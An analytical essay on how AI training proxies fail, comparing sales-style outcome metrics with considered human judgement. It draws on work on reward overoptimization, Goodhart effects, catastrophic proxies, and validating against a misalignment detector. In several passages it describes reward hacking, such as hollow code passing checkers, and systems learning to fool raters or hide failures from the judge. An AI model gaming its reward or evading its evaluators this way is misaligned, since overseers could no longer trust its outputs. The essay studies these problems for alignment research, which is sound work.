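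The extremal effect occurs when selection pushes a system outside the range in which people observed the link between proxy and goal. Customers who look at ten washing machines may return fewer than customers who look at two, but an assistant that shows them two hundred will only exhaust them. The same problem arises when a model predicts considered judgement. The model may have learned from ordinary chats that careful customers like thorough answers, and then give its top score to a forty-page comparison, although no careful customer has ever rated one.

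The causal effect occurs when someone changes the proxy, or something connected to it, without changing the goal. Few returns usually mean customers are satisfied, but if the assistant hides the returns form, returns fall without customers becoming any happier. Similarly, careful customers may trust advice that cites repair statistics because sound advice often cites them, but an assistant can add statistics to unsound advice.

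The adversarial effect occurs only when another party has its own goals, like the residents of Hanoi who bred rats for the bounty. A manufacturer could buy its own machines to climb the retailer's sales ranking. It could also plant false reliability reports where diligent customers will look, which would fool only those who do the research. In Turner's argument about fooled evaluators, the other party is the trained system itself.

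These definitions apply equally to both kinds of proxy, because they require only a goal and a measure that differs from it. Reflection can change the size of each effect. It should reduce noise and expose some causal tricks, since a customer who has an afternoon to think may check the statistics. But reflection doesn't help with the forty-page comparison if no customer ever sees it.

### A gold model and smaller imitations of it

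Measuring overoptimization requires both the proxy score and the true score, and collecting enough human ratings to supply the true score is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judge with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which marked the higher-scoring reply in each pair it was shown. They trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores.

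They optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n*, they sampled *n* replies from the language model and kept the one the proxy scored highest. In reinforcement learning, they used the proxy's scores to update the model itself. They measured how far each method moved the system from its original behaviour with KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, in units called nats. Picking the best of 1,000 replies gives a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

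Write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score *R* followed these curves:

- best-of-*n*: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient *α* reflects how fast the true score improves, and *β* how fast that improvement erodes. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-*n* peaks at 6.25 nats, which means picking the best of about 1,400 replies. Choosing from more replies than that lowers the gold-standard score, even though the proxy score keeps rising.

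The best-of-*n* formula also predicted the results for up to 60,000 replies, although the team had seen results for only up to 1,000 when they chose it.

Larger proxies led to better gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could hold *α* constant across all sizes and vary only *β*. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalizing the system for moving away from its original behaviour worked like stopping early and didn't improve the best trade-off, though the researchers caution that this could depend on their training settings.

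The size of the system being trained had little effect on how much it exploited the proxy. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is some evidence against the worry that a more capable system will exploit a judge more. But both models were tiny by current standards, and in the coding tests of *ImpossibleBench*, stronger models generally cheated more.

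Independent, normally distributed noise alone can't explain the fall in the gold score, so noise of a different kind or other Goodhart effects must have caused it. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score is the gold score plus such noise, the gold score rises by a fixed share of any rise in the proxy score. That share is the variance of the gold score divided by the variance of the proxy score, so if the gold score and the noise have equal variance, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score.

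Because the gold model stands for the judge, the experiment measures only how far the judge's scores differ from those of the model that predicts them. By design, the judge's scores match the intended goal exactly. Replacing hurried raters with reflective ones would bring real judgments closer to the goal, but an AI could still exploit errors in the model that predicts those judgments. A retailer that trains directly on real sales avoids this problem because it has no predictor to exploit. Outcome metrics lose that advantage when a company trains on predicted outcomes, as social media companies do for their feeds.

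Careful judgements are expensive, so the number a proxy needs matters a good deal. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the true quality of each possible reply as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. Let *M* be the number of comparisons, *K* the KL divergence that developers allow, and *p* the share of all replies that are relevant to a given request. They prove that the average improvement in true quality can't exceed

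σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

When *p* is one in a hundred, a million comparisons allow an improvement of at most about 4.5*σ*, and a thousand allow about 2.5*σ*. So the retailer could give up 99.9% of its ratings in exchange for better ones and lose less than half of the possible gain. It would also have to stop optimizing much sooner. With a thousand comparisons, it could gain nothing more beyond about 3 nats, roughly the best of 55 replies, whereas with a million the limit would be nearly 10 nats.

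Aouad and colleagues tested this form of curve with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons. The curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The law applies to any signal learned from comparisons, however long people spent making them. It assumes that the comparisons reflect true quality apart from random noise, so it doesn't cover a judge who makes the same mistake every time.

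### Rare and very large errors

A proxy that is usually about right may still greatly overrate a few replies. Developers often hope that penalizing KL divergence from the original model will keep a system away from those replies. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether the penalty works depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If they become rarer quickly (light tails), the best policies reach arbitrarily high true value as developers loosen the penalty. If they become rarer slowly (heavy tails), some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while doing no better than the original model.

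If the chance of an error larger than *r* is 1/r² for large *r*, the proxy overrates one reply in a trillion by at least a million points. A system that produced such replies 0.1% of the time would raise its average score by at least 1,000 points while moving only about 0.02 nats from its original behaviour. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, the same change would move the system around 500 million nats.

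Kwa and colleagues found that the errors in the reward models they measured were consistent with light tails. They warn that errors in future sources of reward may have heavy tails, because heavy tails are common in the real world. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes a penalty based on a different measure, Rényi divergence, to limit how far training can shift a system towards extreme replies. If the tails meet a technical condition, any fixed limit on this divergence also limits how high the proxy score can rise, but it doesn't guarantee that true value rises.

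The theorem covers any proxy, but its assumption about tails may fit some proxies better than others. A careful customer using a scale from 1 to 5 can't overrate a purchase by more than 4 points. Revenue has no such ceiling, and one fraudulent bulk order could outweigh everything the assistant did honestly. Considered judgement therefore looks safer in this respect. However, a developer could get much of the same protection by capping the metric, and a model that predicts ratings may give scores outside the scale.

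### Proxies that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model a world with several attributes that people value, such as a washing machine's quietness, durability and affordability. Increasing any attribute uses limited resources. They consider a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest.

They prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If durability were still above its minimum, the manufacturer could score higher by fitting cheaper parts and spending the savings on an attribute the proxy counts, so optimization would not have finished.

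Omitted attributes might matter little, so the result requires a further condition, which Neth calls Compactness. For any level of true value, the states that are within the resource limits and at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, nobody can keep sacrificing one attribute for others without running out of resources or letting true value fall below that level. Given this condition, if the minimum possible value of an omitted attribute is low enough, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes true value below any chosen level and keeps it there.

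Neth finds Compactness both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the harm still depends on the floor. If the law required every machine to last ten years, ignoring durability could do only limited damage. It is too strong because it rules out any measure of value that has a lower limit, although proxies can clearly fail under such measures.

He offers two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance holds when every best attainable state has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then always falls short of the best. Actual Balance, which is stronger, holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every attainable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy is then always worse than doing nothing. The retailer meets this stronger condition if its machines now last for years and no other quality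 could make up for a machine breaking within a week. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states as better or worse, not a numerical scale of value.

These results apply to any evaluation that leaves out durability, whether it comes from a sales dashboard or a person. But a metric leaves things out by design, while a careful customer can in principle respond to anything they notice. The theorem about omitted attributes would not apply to a judge who responded to every attribute people value. It still applies to what the judge can't notice, such as a motor that will wear out in year six, or the cheaper dishwasher that the customer in the hindsight experiment never saw.

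### Proxies that are almost right

Neth points out that a proxy can include everything people value and still weigh it wrongly, and a careful customer is probably closer to this case. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade those attributes off at different rates than people do.

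An attainable state is Pareto optimal if no change can improve one attribute without worsening another. Cross and colleagues prove that if the set of attainable states is bounded, every Pareto-optimal state scores highest under some such proxy. In their example, a restaurant's AI system is meant to promote both meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. One possible proxy still leads it to buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely. This failure is milder than the one Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, because the system still makes every improvement to one attribute that doesn't worsen another.

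The same paper examines how closely a system's values must match people's for unlimited optimization to be safe. It calls a proxy catastrophic if unlimited optimization drives true value to its lowest level, whatever the method of optimizing. Suppose people regard no state as perfect, and developers can guarantee that the two sets of values differ in at most a share *β* of all possible states. This guarantee rules out a catastrophic proxy only if *β* is less than one divided by the number of states, which means the values must match in every state.

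Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction that has two switches and so four settings, one of which makes two trains crash. A system could value the other three settings exactly as people do but rate the crash highest, and so disagree with people about only a quarter of the settings. A junction with twenty switches has more than a million settings, so the disagreement could cover less than one in a million of them and still be fatal.

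If people regard some states as perfect, the test can be a little looser, because a catastrophic proxy must also be wrong about all of those states. In a continuous world, no test of this sort is strict enough. The proof takes people's values and adds a narrow spike in value at the worst state. The resulting proxy matches people's values almost everywhere but ranks the worst state above all others.

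These theorems apply equally to outcome metrics and reflective approval, because they concern the values a system ends up with, not the signal that trained it. They assume that developers test those values once and that optimization is then unlimited. They prove only that catastrophic proxies exist. The authors accept that the spiked proxy isn't natural, and that estimating the danger would require knowing which values training tends to produce.

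Christiano's "crater" argument was about this. The existence of catastrophic proxies doesn't refute his argument, but it means that a proxy could agree closely with careful judges and still be catastrophic.

### Scoring outcomes and scoring actions

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes objectives that score outcomes from objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating what people do. It calls the first kind consequentialist and the second deontological, and its theorems cover only the first. The distinction doesn't depend on whether a human does the scoring.

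In Marklund and colleagues' model, developers set the proxy before the system learns how the world works. The system then learns this thoroughly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. The researchers define a catastrophe as a result below some threshold between two benchmarks. The first is the best result from a policy chosen in complete ignorance, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, useless but mostly harmless. The second is the result of competently maximizing an arbitrary goal unrelated to anything people want, which the researchers expect to be much worse.

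To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry enough information about what people want. The theorem gives a lower limit:

information ≥ D/p

Here *p* is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the ways the world might be. *D* measures the gap between the threshold and the result of maximizing an arbitrary goal. A useful proxy has to identify many good outcomes, because any one of them might be unattainable, and the number required grows as *p* shrinks.

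How much information the proxy needs depends on these quantities. Suppose *p* is one in a million, the threshold is 0.5 on a scale that ends at 1, and the arbitrary goal's result is 0.001, including the theorem's allowance for variation. Then *D* is about 4 bits and the proxy needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is manageable. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent that runs a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

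They also assume that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, or about which outcomes are attainable. Their second theorem allows people to value all the outcomes within a group equally, but still assumes that one group reveals nothing about another. Real preferences generalize better than that, since someone who learns that one train crash is bad can infer a good deal about other crashes. The authors argue that generalization is unlikely to solve the problem, but leave a fuller treatment to later work.

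Marklund and colleagues' theorem also covers reward models fitted to people's choices when those models score a whole course of events. A careful human verdict on the assistant's entire year of service therefore falls under the theorem, as do the year's sales. Christiano's Arthur and MONA fall outside it because they rely on approval of single actions based on foresight, though that doesn't prove them safe.

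The boundary also depends on what developers do with the scores, because a system that maximizes the sum of its approvals over a long task is again pursuing a kind of outcome. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case where this fails badly. The true reward is a large amount, *M*, for reaching a final goal. The proxy is the same but also gives *M*/20 at an intermediate step. Reaching the final goal sends the system back to an ordinary state for a very long time, so a system that maximizes its average proxy reward stays at the intermediate step forever.

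Foresight approval makes this mistake easy, because a judge who approves of an action is usually counting what it will lead to. If a retailer added up the approval for each friendly and useful question its assistant asked, the assistant could score highest by never making a recommendation. MONA avoids this by not adding later approvals to the reward for earlier actions. Rewarding only sales also avoids it, because the assistant gets no reward before the sale.

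### When to stop optimizing

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a proxy can carry, some proxy and some positive level of optimization pressure together beat the harmless benchmark. This requires only that policies that look equally good without the proxy sometimes differ in practice. A weak signal from customers or accounts can do some good if developers stop optimizing in time.

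*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Jacek Karwowski and others, studies when to stop training on a proxy reward. It represents each policy as a point that records how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in the same space. Training first moves straight in the proxy's direction, and true reward rises as long as the two directions are less than 90° apart. When training reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, the proxy and true reward diverge once optimization reaches a face where they disagree.

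If developers know that the true reward lies within 30° of the proxy, any movement within 60° of the proxy is within 90° of the true reward and can't reduce it. A cautious rule is therefore to stop when they can raise the proxy only by moving at a wider angle than 60°. Because the rule is designed for the worst case, they may stop while real gains remain. The same geometry applies whether the proxy is sales or considered judgement, but the angle between the proxy and the true reward differs, and developers need a better measure than the proxy to put a limit on it.

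Neth considers a less demanding rule, which is to keep optimizing until things get worse overall, then stop and build a better proxy. Following it requires knowing whether true value is falling, though not measuring it exactly. This can be difficult because harm may appear late and may have an unrelated cause. The rule therefore favours proxies whose failures people notice, which for the retailer probably means sales rather than considered judgement.

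Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy during optimization so that it always tracks the attributes that true value is most and least sensitive to. Under their assumptions, which include holding every other attribute constant, this reaches the best attainable state. Neth objects that the method requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true value, and that anyone who could do this would hardly need a proxy.

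### Many requirements in place of one proxy

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes treating the intended goal as a large population of specific requirements instead of looking for a single good proxy. Each requirement specifies how errors are scored, in which situations, and how much error is acceptable. Developers train the system on some requirements and test it on others drawn from the same population. If it passes, it has learned more than the particular measures it was trained on.

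The main example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. A model can improve its average score by predicting more exactly where people drive on a wide, empty road, even as it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. If hazards have a separate requirement, the improvement on empty roads can't make up for failing it, because the model gets no credit for exceeding a requirement it already meets.

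They also calculate how much testing is enough. Suppose errors run from 0 to 1, and developers want to detect any system that misses its threshold by more than 0.1 on more than 5% of requirements. They can draw 120 new requirements and test each in 35 situations. A system that bad would have at most a 5% chance of passing all 120. These numbers don't depend on the system's size or complexity, but developers must finish training before they draw the test requirements. If they use the results to improve the system, they need new requirements for the next test.

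A second method gives more weight to the training requirements the system is still failing. Under strong assumptions, including that training reliably finds a near-best model for any weighting, the final mixture of models meets all the training requirements. The paper leaves open how many requirements a system must train on before it will also meet new ones.

The framework treats tests, sales figures and careful ratings alike, since any of them can score a requirement. Its conclusions depend on the assumption that the population of requirements represents what people want, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that choosing this population well is still an open problem. Considered judgement may be more useful for choosing the requirements than for scoring them. For example, a few maintainers could spend a week listing what makes code acceptable, without anyone training a system to win their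 approval.

Held-out requirements also give less protection if the same judge scores all of them. A system that has learned one judge's blind spots, as the model in Wen and colleagues' study did, would pass every requirement that depends on that judge, including the held-out ones.

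## A standard for calling one proxy safer than another

A developer choosing between two proxies can score some ordinary outputs with each proxy and with a better measure, then keep the proxy that agrees more closely with the better measure. This check takes little effort and is often sensible, but it can lead the developer to pick the more dangerous proxy. Training moves the system towards whatever scores highest, so a few rare outputs can matter more than all the ordinary ones.

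### Two proxies and a rare exploit

In an invented example, a system chooses among options whose true value follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Proxy A gives the true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. But one option in 1,000 is an exploit, which A scores above every ordinary option although its true value is −10. Proxy B gives the true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and has no exploits.

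The system looks at *n* options and takes the one with the highest proxy score. If none of them is an exploit, the average true value of its choice is

m(n) / √(1 + σ²)

where *m(n)* is the average maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution and *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise. The divisor is about 1.12 for A and 1.41 for B. With A, the chance that at least one of the options is an exploit is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, and the system then gets −10.

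| Options searched | Chance of an exploit under A | Average true value, A | Average true value, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.26 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.08 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | −5.3 | 2.29 |

A is better with ten options, but B becomes better at a little over thirty. With 1,000 options, the system using A picks an exploit in nearly two out of three searches.

Correlation doesn't reveal this. Among ordinary options, the correlation with true value is 0.89 for A and 0.71 for B. A still ranks higher when the exploits are included. If each one scores 6, enough to beat practically any ordinary option, A's correlation is about 0.79. Someone who checks 100 random options has a 90% chance of finding no exploit, and would have to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

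B's lead depends on the assumption that it has no exploits. If it has exploits of the same kind as A's, it keeps its lead at 1,000 options only if they are rarer than about 0.95 in 1,000, which is almost A's rate. So at this level of search the extra noise hardly matters, and the comparison depends almost entirely on which proxy has fewer exploits. The exploit rate is also the quantity a developer is least likely to have measured.

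Either kind of proxy could be A. Tests for code are an obvious candidate. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a category of 2,243 recorded runs in which a hollow implementation passed the checker. But considered judgement could also be A if there are a few wrong arguments that nearly everyone accepts after an afternoon's thought.

A weak correlation doesn't always make a proxy useless, either. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that, however low the correlation between proxy and true reward, there is at least one decision problem where a developer can still reach the best policy by maximizing a lower bound derived in the paper instead of the proxy itself. The proof shows only that such a problem exists, so it's no reason to trust a weak proxy in general.

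### Four tests at equal capability and equal usefulness

In a fair comparison, the systems trained on the two proxies should be equally capable and equally useful by the reference standard. A weak system finds few exploits, so it makes any proxy look safe. If usefulness differed, a proxy could look safe because the system learned almost nothing from it, as with the learned approval in the follow-up to MONA.

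In the example, a system using proxy A reaches an average value of 1.26 by searching ten options, and a system using proxy B has to search 17 to match it. At that average value, the system using A picks an exploit about once in 100 searches, and the system using B never does. B is the safer proxy, and a developer may well accept searching seven more options each time to use it.

With those conditions in place, a developer can compare proxies by how well each tracks the intended goal, how much optimization pressure it can withstand before it fails, how large and how reversible the resulting loss is, and whether anyone notices the failure.

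A proxy has to track what people want across the outputs the system could reach, as well as those it usually produces. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue about training on human feedback, two people disagree about where errors matter. One argued that an approximate measure of what people want is fine if it is approximately right everywhere, and that the trouble comes from regions where it is wildly wrong. The other answered that when he tried, at 20, to read as many pages a day as possible, he ended up choosing lighter books, because page count was a poor guide to which ordinary books were worth reading. He accepted that wild errors are the dangerous kind, but thought some situations are too unlikely for errors there to matter. A developer therefore needs to check both the familiar range and the places where training is likely to push the system.

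The pressure a proxy survives is the amount of optimization after which the reference measure stops rising. Developers already apply this limit roughly. According to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, they restrict the number of reinforcement learning steps so that the trained model doesn't learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. In the example, the reference measure stops rising for A after a search of about thirty options, but it is still rising for B at 1,000. A test at low pressure can therefore rank the proxies in the wrong order.

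The size of a loss depends partly on how long it continues. Suppose a retailer's assistant serves 100,000 customers a day. If it misleads 5% of them under one proxy and someone stops it after four days, it will have misled 20,000 people. If it misleads 0.1% under another proxy but nobody notices for 600 days, it will have misled 60,000. The average loss also may not show who bears it. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300, and signs of actual harm were more common where vulnerability was greater.

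Some losses can't be undone. The conceptual analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats preventing harm and recovering from it as separate capacities, though it notes that the same institutions may support both and that preparation for recovery starts before anything fails. This distinction is also useful at a much smaller scale. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update, but not the advice that people had already acted on.

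A proxy that does better on all four tests is safer. When the results are mixed, no formula can decide which proxy is safer, but the stakes give some guidance. Noticing a failure helps only if someone can still do something about it, so a proxy for systems that could cause permanent harm must keep losses small, however visible its failures are. For a shopping assistant, visibility may matter most, because returns and refunds repair most of the damage.

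### When the judge is also the alarm

Christiano hoped that people would notice when an approval-directed system failed, as they would in his example of the apathetic Hugh. The objection is that the system is trained to get Hugh's approval, so it is learning to satisfy the same person who should report its failures.

In the dialogue on biased ratings, one participant describes how training can produce misleading outputs without any intention to deceive. Some outputs misrepresent things by accident. Training discourages the ones the rater catches and reinforces the ones the rater misses, so over time the accidental misrepresentations become more sophisticated.

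An invented example shows the effect on the alarm. An assistant gives 100 misleading replies, half of them crude and half subtle. In each round, the judge catches 80% of the crude ones and 10% of the subtle ones, and training removes those. The judge catches 45 in the first round, leaving 55, of which 45 are subtle. It catches 12 or 13 in the second round and about 6 of the remaining 43 in the third. The number caught has then fallen by 87%, while the number of misleading replies has fallen by only a little over half. The judge is as careful as before, but almost all the remaining replies are subtle ones, which it rarely catches. Real training would be worse in one respect, because it would also make the surviving replies more common.

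Whether the hope or the objection applies depends on the kind of error. Christiano's example involves carelessness, which makes work worse in a way that anyone who uses it can see. Turner's objections concern exploits, which make work look better, and the people who use that work may be no better able than the judge to detect the problem.

Training on an outcome metric has an advantage here because it leaves human judgement out of the target. When Facebook optimized for interactions, users could still say that their feeds had got worse. But the advantage shrinks if the metric includes human reactions. A system scored on sales minus complaints gains by making complaints harder to file, and a more capable one might gain by keeping customers content with a bad purchase.

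The same dialogue contains a reason not to overstate the danger. Ratings reward both looking good and being good, so one participant expected the system to become partly motivated to be good, which would count against ruthless plans to deceive. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much ratings reward each.

Developers could measure whether a judge still catches bad outputs as training goes on. They could regularly give a sample of outputs to a fresh judge, who has more time and help and whose verdicts never enter training, and compare the verdicts. If the training judge's approval keeps rising and the fresh judge's doesn't, the system is learning to win approval without improving its outputs. Wen and colleagues made a similar comparison using hidden tests.

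### Where the truth comes from

All four tests need a reference standard, and each experiment had one. The coding studies had hidden tests, the television shop experiment had a written requirement, the MONA team had designed the exploit and so could recognize it, and Gao and colleagues declared one model to be correct. Nobody has such a standard for judging whether a person got good advice about a marriage or whether a political argument left its readers better informed. Goals like these are the reason people want reflective approval.

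Expert judges are the usual substitute. They are noisy, as METR's maintainers were, but a developer can reduce noise by asking several experts. A bias that experts share with one of the proxies is harder to deal with. Suppose considered judgement, sales and an expert's verdict each equal the true value plus an error, and the true value and all three errors have a standard deviation of 1. The customer's and the expert's errors have a correlation of 0.5, because both are careful people looking at the same evidence, while the errors in sales are unrelated. Considered judgement then has a correlation of 0.75 with the expert's verdict, and sales only 0.50. Considered judgement looks better in this comparison, although the two proxies are equally good. An expert is therefore more useful as a reference when they know something that the judges in training didn't, such as what a repair shop sees.

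Later regret comes from the person the advice was for, and it works well as a measure for something like a television with the wrong screen. It is unreliable for larger decisions because the decision can change the person. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on how preferences form. After making a choice, people often come to value what they chose more and what they rejected less. This happens most when their preferences were weak or uncertain, which is also when they are most likely to ask for advice. People who have invested in a failing course of action also tend to persist with it. Both effects make bad advice look better in a later survey than it was.

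Sharma and colleagues describe a related problem, in which someone who acts on distorted beliefs may end up in situations that reflect those beliefs, and the effect can compound. They compare this to people who lose themselves in a relationship for decades. Such a person may report no regret for a very long time.

Kanwal and Tran also conclude that asking people for a preference influences it. They cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when its results were described in terms of survival rather than deaths, although the probabilities were identical. A participant in the dialogue on ratings, partly recalling a psychology textbook, made a similar point that the happiness people predict, feel at the time and later remember don't match well. At a theme park, queues might take up 95% of the day but only 30% of the memory. If an assistant recommends the park, whether the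 advice was good depends on which kind of happiness counts, and more reflection won't make the three match.

Kanwal and Tran would therefore stop treating preferences as a fixed target. They want developers to ask how a system changes what people want over time, and whether people understand those changes, endorse them on reflection and are protected from manipulation. Nobody has turned their proposal into a test for comparing two proxies, but it suggests also measuring how far each system moved the standard by which people later judged it. If customers report no regret because an assistant spent a year teaching them to like what it sells, their lack of regret isn't evidence in the assistant's favor.

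In some domains the truth becomes clear later. Faults in code appear when people use it, borrowers repay their loans or don't, and forecasts come true or fail. A developer could train one system on early outcome metrics and another on considered judgements made at the same time, wait two years, and see which gave better advice. A faster version would use old decisions and ask judges what they would have approved of in 2020 with only the information available then. The developer would have to keep later information from both the judges and the models, which is difficult when the models' training data includes it.

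A proxy that succeeds in these domains might not succeed in others. Outcome metrics eventually become accurate there, so these domains are unusually favorable to metrics in the long run. They also tend to involve facts more than values. A person who judges well which borrowers will repay may have no special skill at judging whether a life went well. Evidence from outcomes that become known later can rule out a bad proxy, but it's weaker support for a good one, and weakest for goals such as Christiano's example of helping Bob decide how to vote.

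### Comparing proxies without a single true goal

Charlie Steiner argues in *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five Alignment Forum posts, that proxies have no single true goal to match, although the search for a reference standard assumes one. In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, he points out that people are physical systems, and that an observer has to choose a way of modelling a person to say what that person prefers. Several models can fit the same facts and still give different answers about what the person wants. He calls the ordinary picture, in which a proxy falls short of a person's true values, Absolute Goodhart. His alternative, Relative Goodhart, compares one reasonable account of what people want with others.

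On easy problems the two pictures look the same. If a customer asks for an 8K television and gets another kind, that is a failure on any sensible account of the customer's wishes. On hard problems, Steiner looks for different signs of trouble. A system might model people in a way they would object to, resolve a conflict between their preferences in a way they dislike, or push the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences.

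Values may exist even if they are hard to infer, but this hardly matters for choosing a proxy, because a developer who can't find the true goal is in the same position as one for whom there isn't any.

Steiner's view suggests ranking two proxies only where every plausible account of the goal ranks them the same way. For the retailer, good advice might mean the lowest cost over ten years, satisfaction after a year, or what the customer would say after going through the alternatives with a repairer. If, on all three measures, the assistant trained on considered judgement does better than the one trained on sales, it is the better assistant. If one does better on cost and the other on satisfaction, the evidence doesn't show which is better, and the retailer has to decide what it cares about.

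The dialogue on ratings gives a reason to require that all the accounts agree. In one participant's example, Alice says she wants a "flurgle", which might be a chair, a petunia, a volcano or a whale, and Bob gives her a petunia. Her uncertainty doesn't mean that any of the four will do, just as a vague goal doesn't entitle a developer to pick whichever account is easiest to measure. The other participant was more optimistic and thought that a very large number of examples might determine every dimension that matters, even if the concept stayed fuzzy. If he is right, the plausible accounts will mostly agree and the rule will often give an answer.

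If he is wrong, the rule will often give no answer. If five accounts were each independently as likely to favour one proxy as the other, all five would agree in only one of 16 comparisons. Real accounts overlap a good deal, so they would agree more often than this, but the rule still gives fewer answers as people add accounts. Someone also has to decide which accounts are plausible, and a company could leave out an account that its product fails. Steiner accepts a circularity of this kind. He thinks that people's preferences about how others should interpret them are part of what a system should learn, and that no deeper justification is necessary.

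The rule is most useful for large losses. People who disagree about what makes advice good mostly agree that advice that ruins a customer is bad, just as the exploits worth −10 would be bad by any standard. The rule is much less useful for small differences between two decent assistants, where a wrong ranking does less harm.

Steiner also applies his view to supervision. Trainers who reward dolphins for each piece of rubbish may teach them to tear it into smaller pieces, and can prevent this by inspecting the whole pool before giving the reward. The general method is to make a good evaluation harder to fake than to earn. He expects it to work, slowly, while people understand what the system is doing, and to fail badly once they don't. Reflective approval is a form of this method, so this is a fair estimate of where it would stop helping.

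One practical objection in the comments to his advice to avoid situations where accounts of our preferences break down is that sometimes every option is unfamiliar. The future differs from the past, and people want advanced AI precisely to invent new things. A retailer's assistant rarely faces this problem, but an AI system doing research would face it constantly. In such cases the rule may not rank either proxy above the other, and caution about acting at all matters more than the choice between them.

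### Considered judgement kept out of training

Developers could also use reflective approval to check a system trained on something else. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains why this can be much better than training on the check. Suppose 10% of a developer's candidate training methods produce an aligned system, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones, but any system that fails could pass after a slight change.

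If the developer adds the test to training, misaligned systems will probably learn to pass it, and about 10% of the resulting systems will be aligned, as before. Suppose the developer instead applies the test only after training, discards any system that fails and starts again with another method. Out of 100 systems, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones pass, so a system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

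The post illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed does speak French. Bob first puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and someone looks up the translation.

A pass mark has the same effect in the example of the two proxies. Suppose a system using the exploitable proxy A checks options one at a time and takes the first that scores in the top tenth. It checks about ten options on average, takes an exploit about 1% of the time and gets an average true value of about 1.46, however many options exist. If the developer raises the pass mark to the top hundredth, 9% of the options that pass are exploits and the average true value falls to about 1.26. So a check with a sensible pass mark can get good results from a proxy that would be disastrous as a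 target, but a stricter mark isn't always better.

Considered judgement seems well suited to checking systems after training, because it is scarce and slow, and it loses its value for detecting problems once systems are trained to satisfy it. A developer could train on tests, sales or quick ratings, then have a panel examine each finished system at length.

The method has costs and limits:

- Only 18% of systems pass in the example, so the developer would expect to train five or six before keeping one. That is affordable for a small model and very expensive for a large one.
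- The starting odds matter a great deal. If 1% of systems are aligned and aligned ones are only twice as likely to pass, a system that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. A second test would help if its mistakes were independent. Two tests as good as the one in the main example would raise the 50% to 90%.
- A commenter pointed out that training methods probably succeed or fail together. If alignment is easy most of them will work, and if it is hard none will. The post's author agreed that the argument matters only where some methods work and others don't.
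- Developers don't really draw methods at random. They use earlier results to choose what to try next, which slowly turns the check into a target. The author expects this to do much less harm than training on the check directly.

Keeping all considered judgement out of training also has a drawback, because it leaves only the weaker signals to learn from. Another commenter objected that reserving a signal for validation isn't always better, since the result depends on both how many aligned systems training produces and how well the test identifies them. Suppose that including some considered judgement in training raised the share of aligned systems from 10% to 40%, but also led half of the misaligned systems to pass the test. A system that passed would then have a 55% chance of being aligned, slightly better than the 50% from keeping the test pure. If the share rose only to 30%, the chance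 would be about 44%. Nobody has measured either effect for human reflection.

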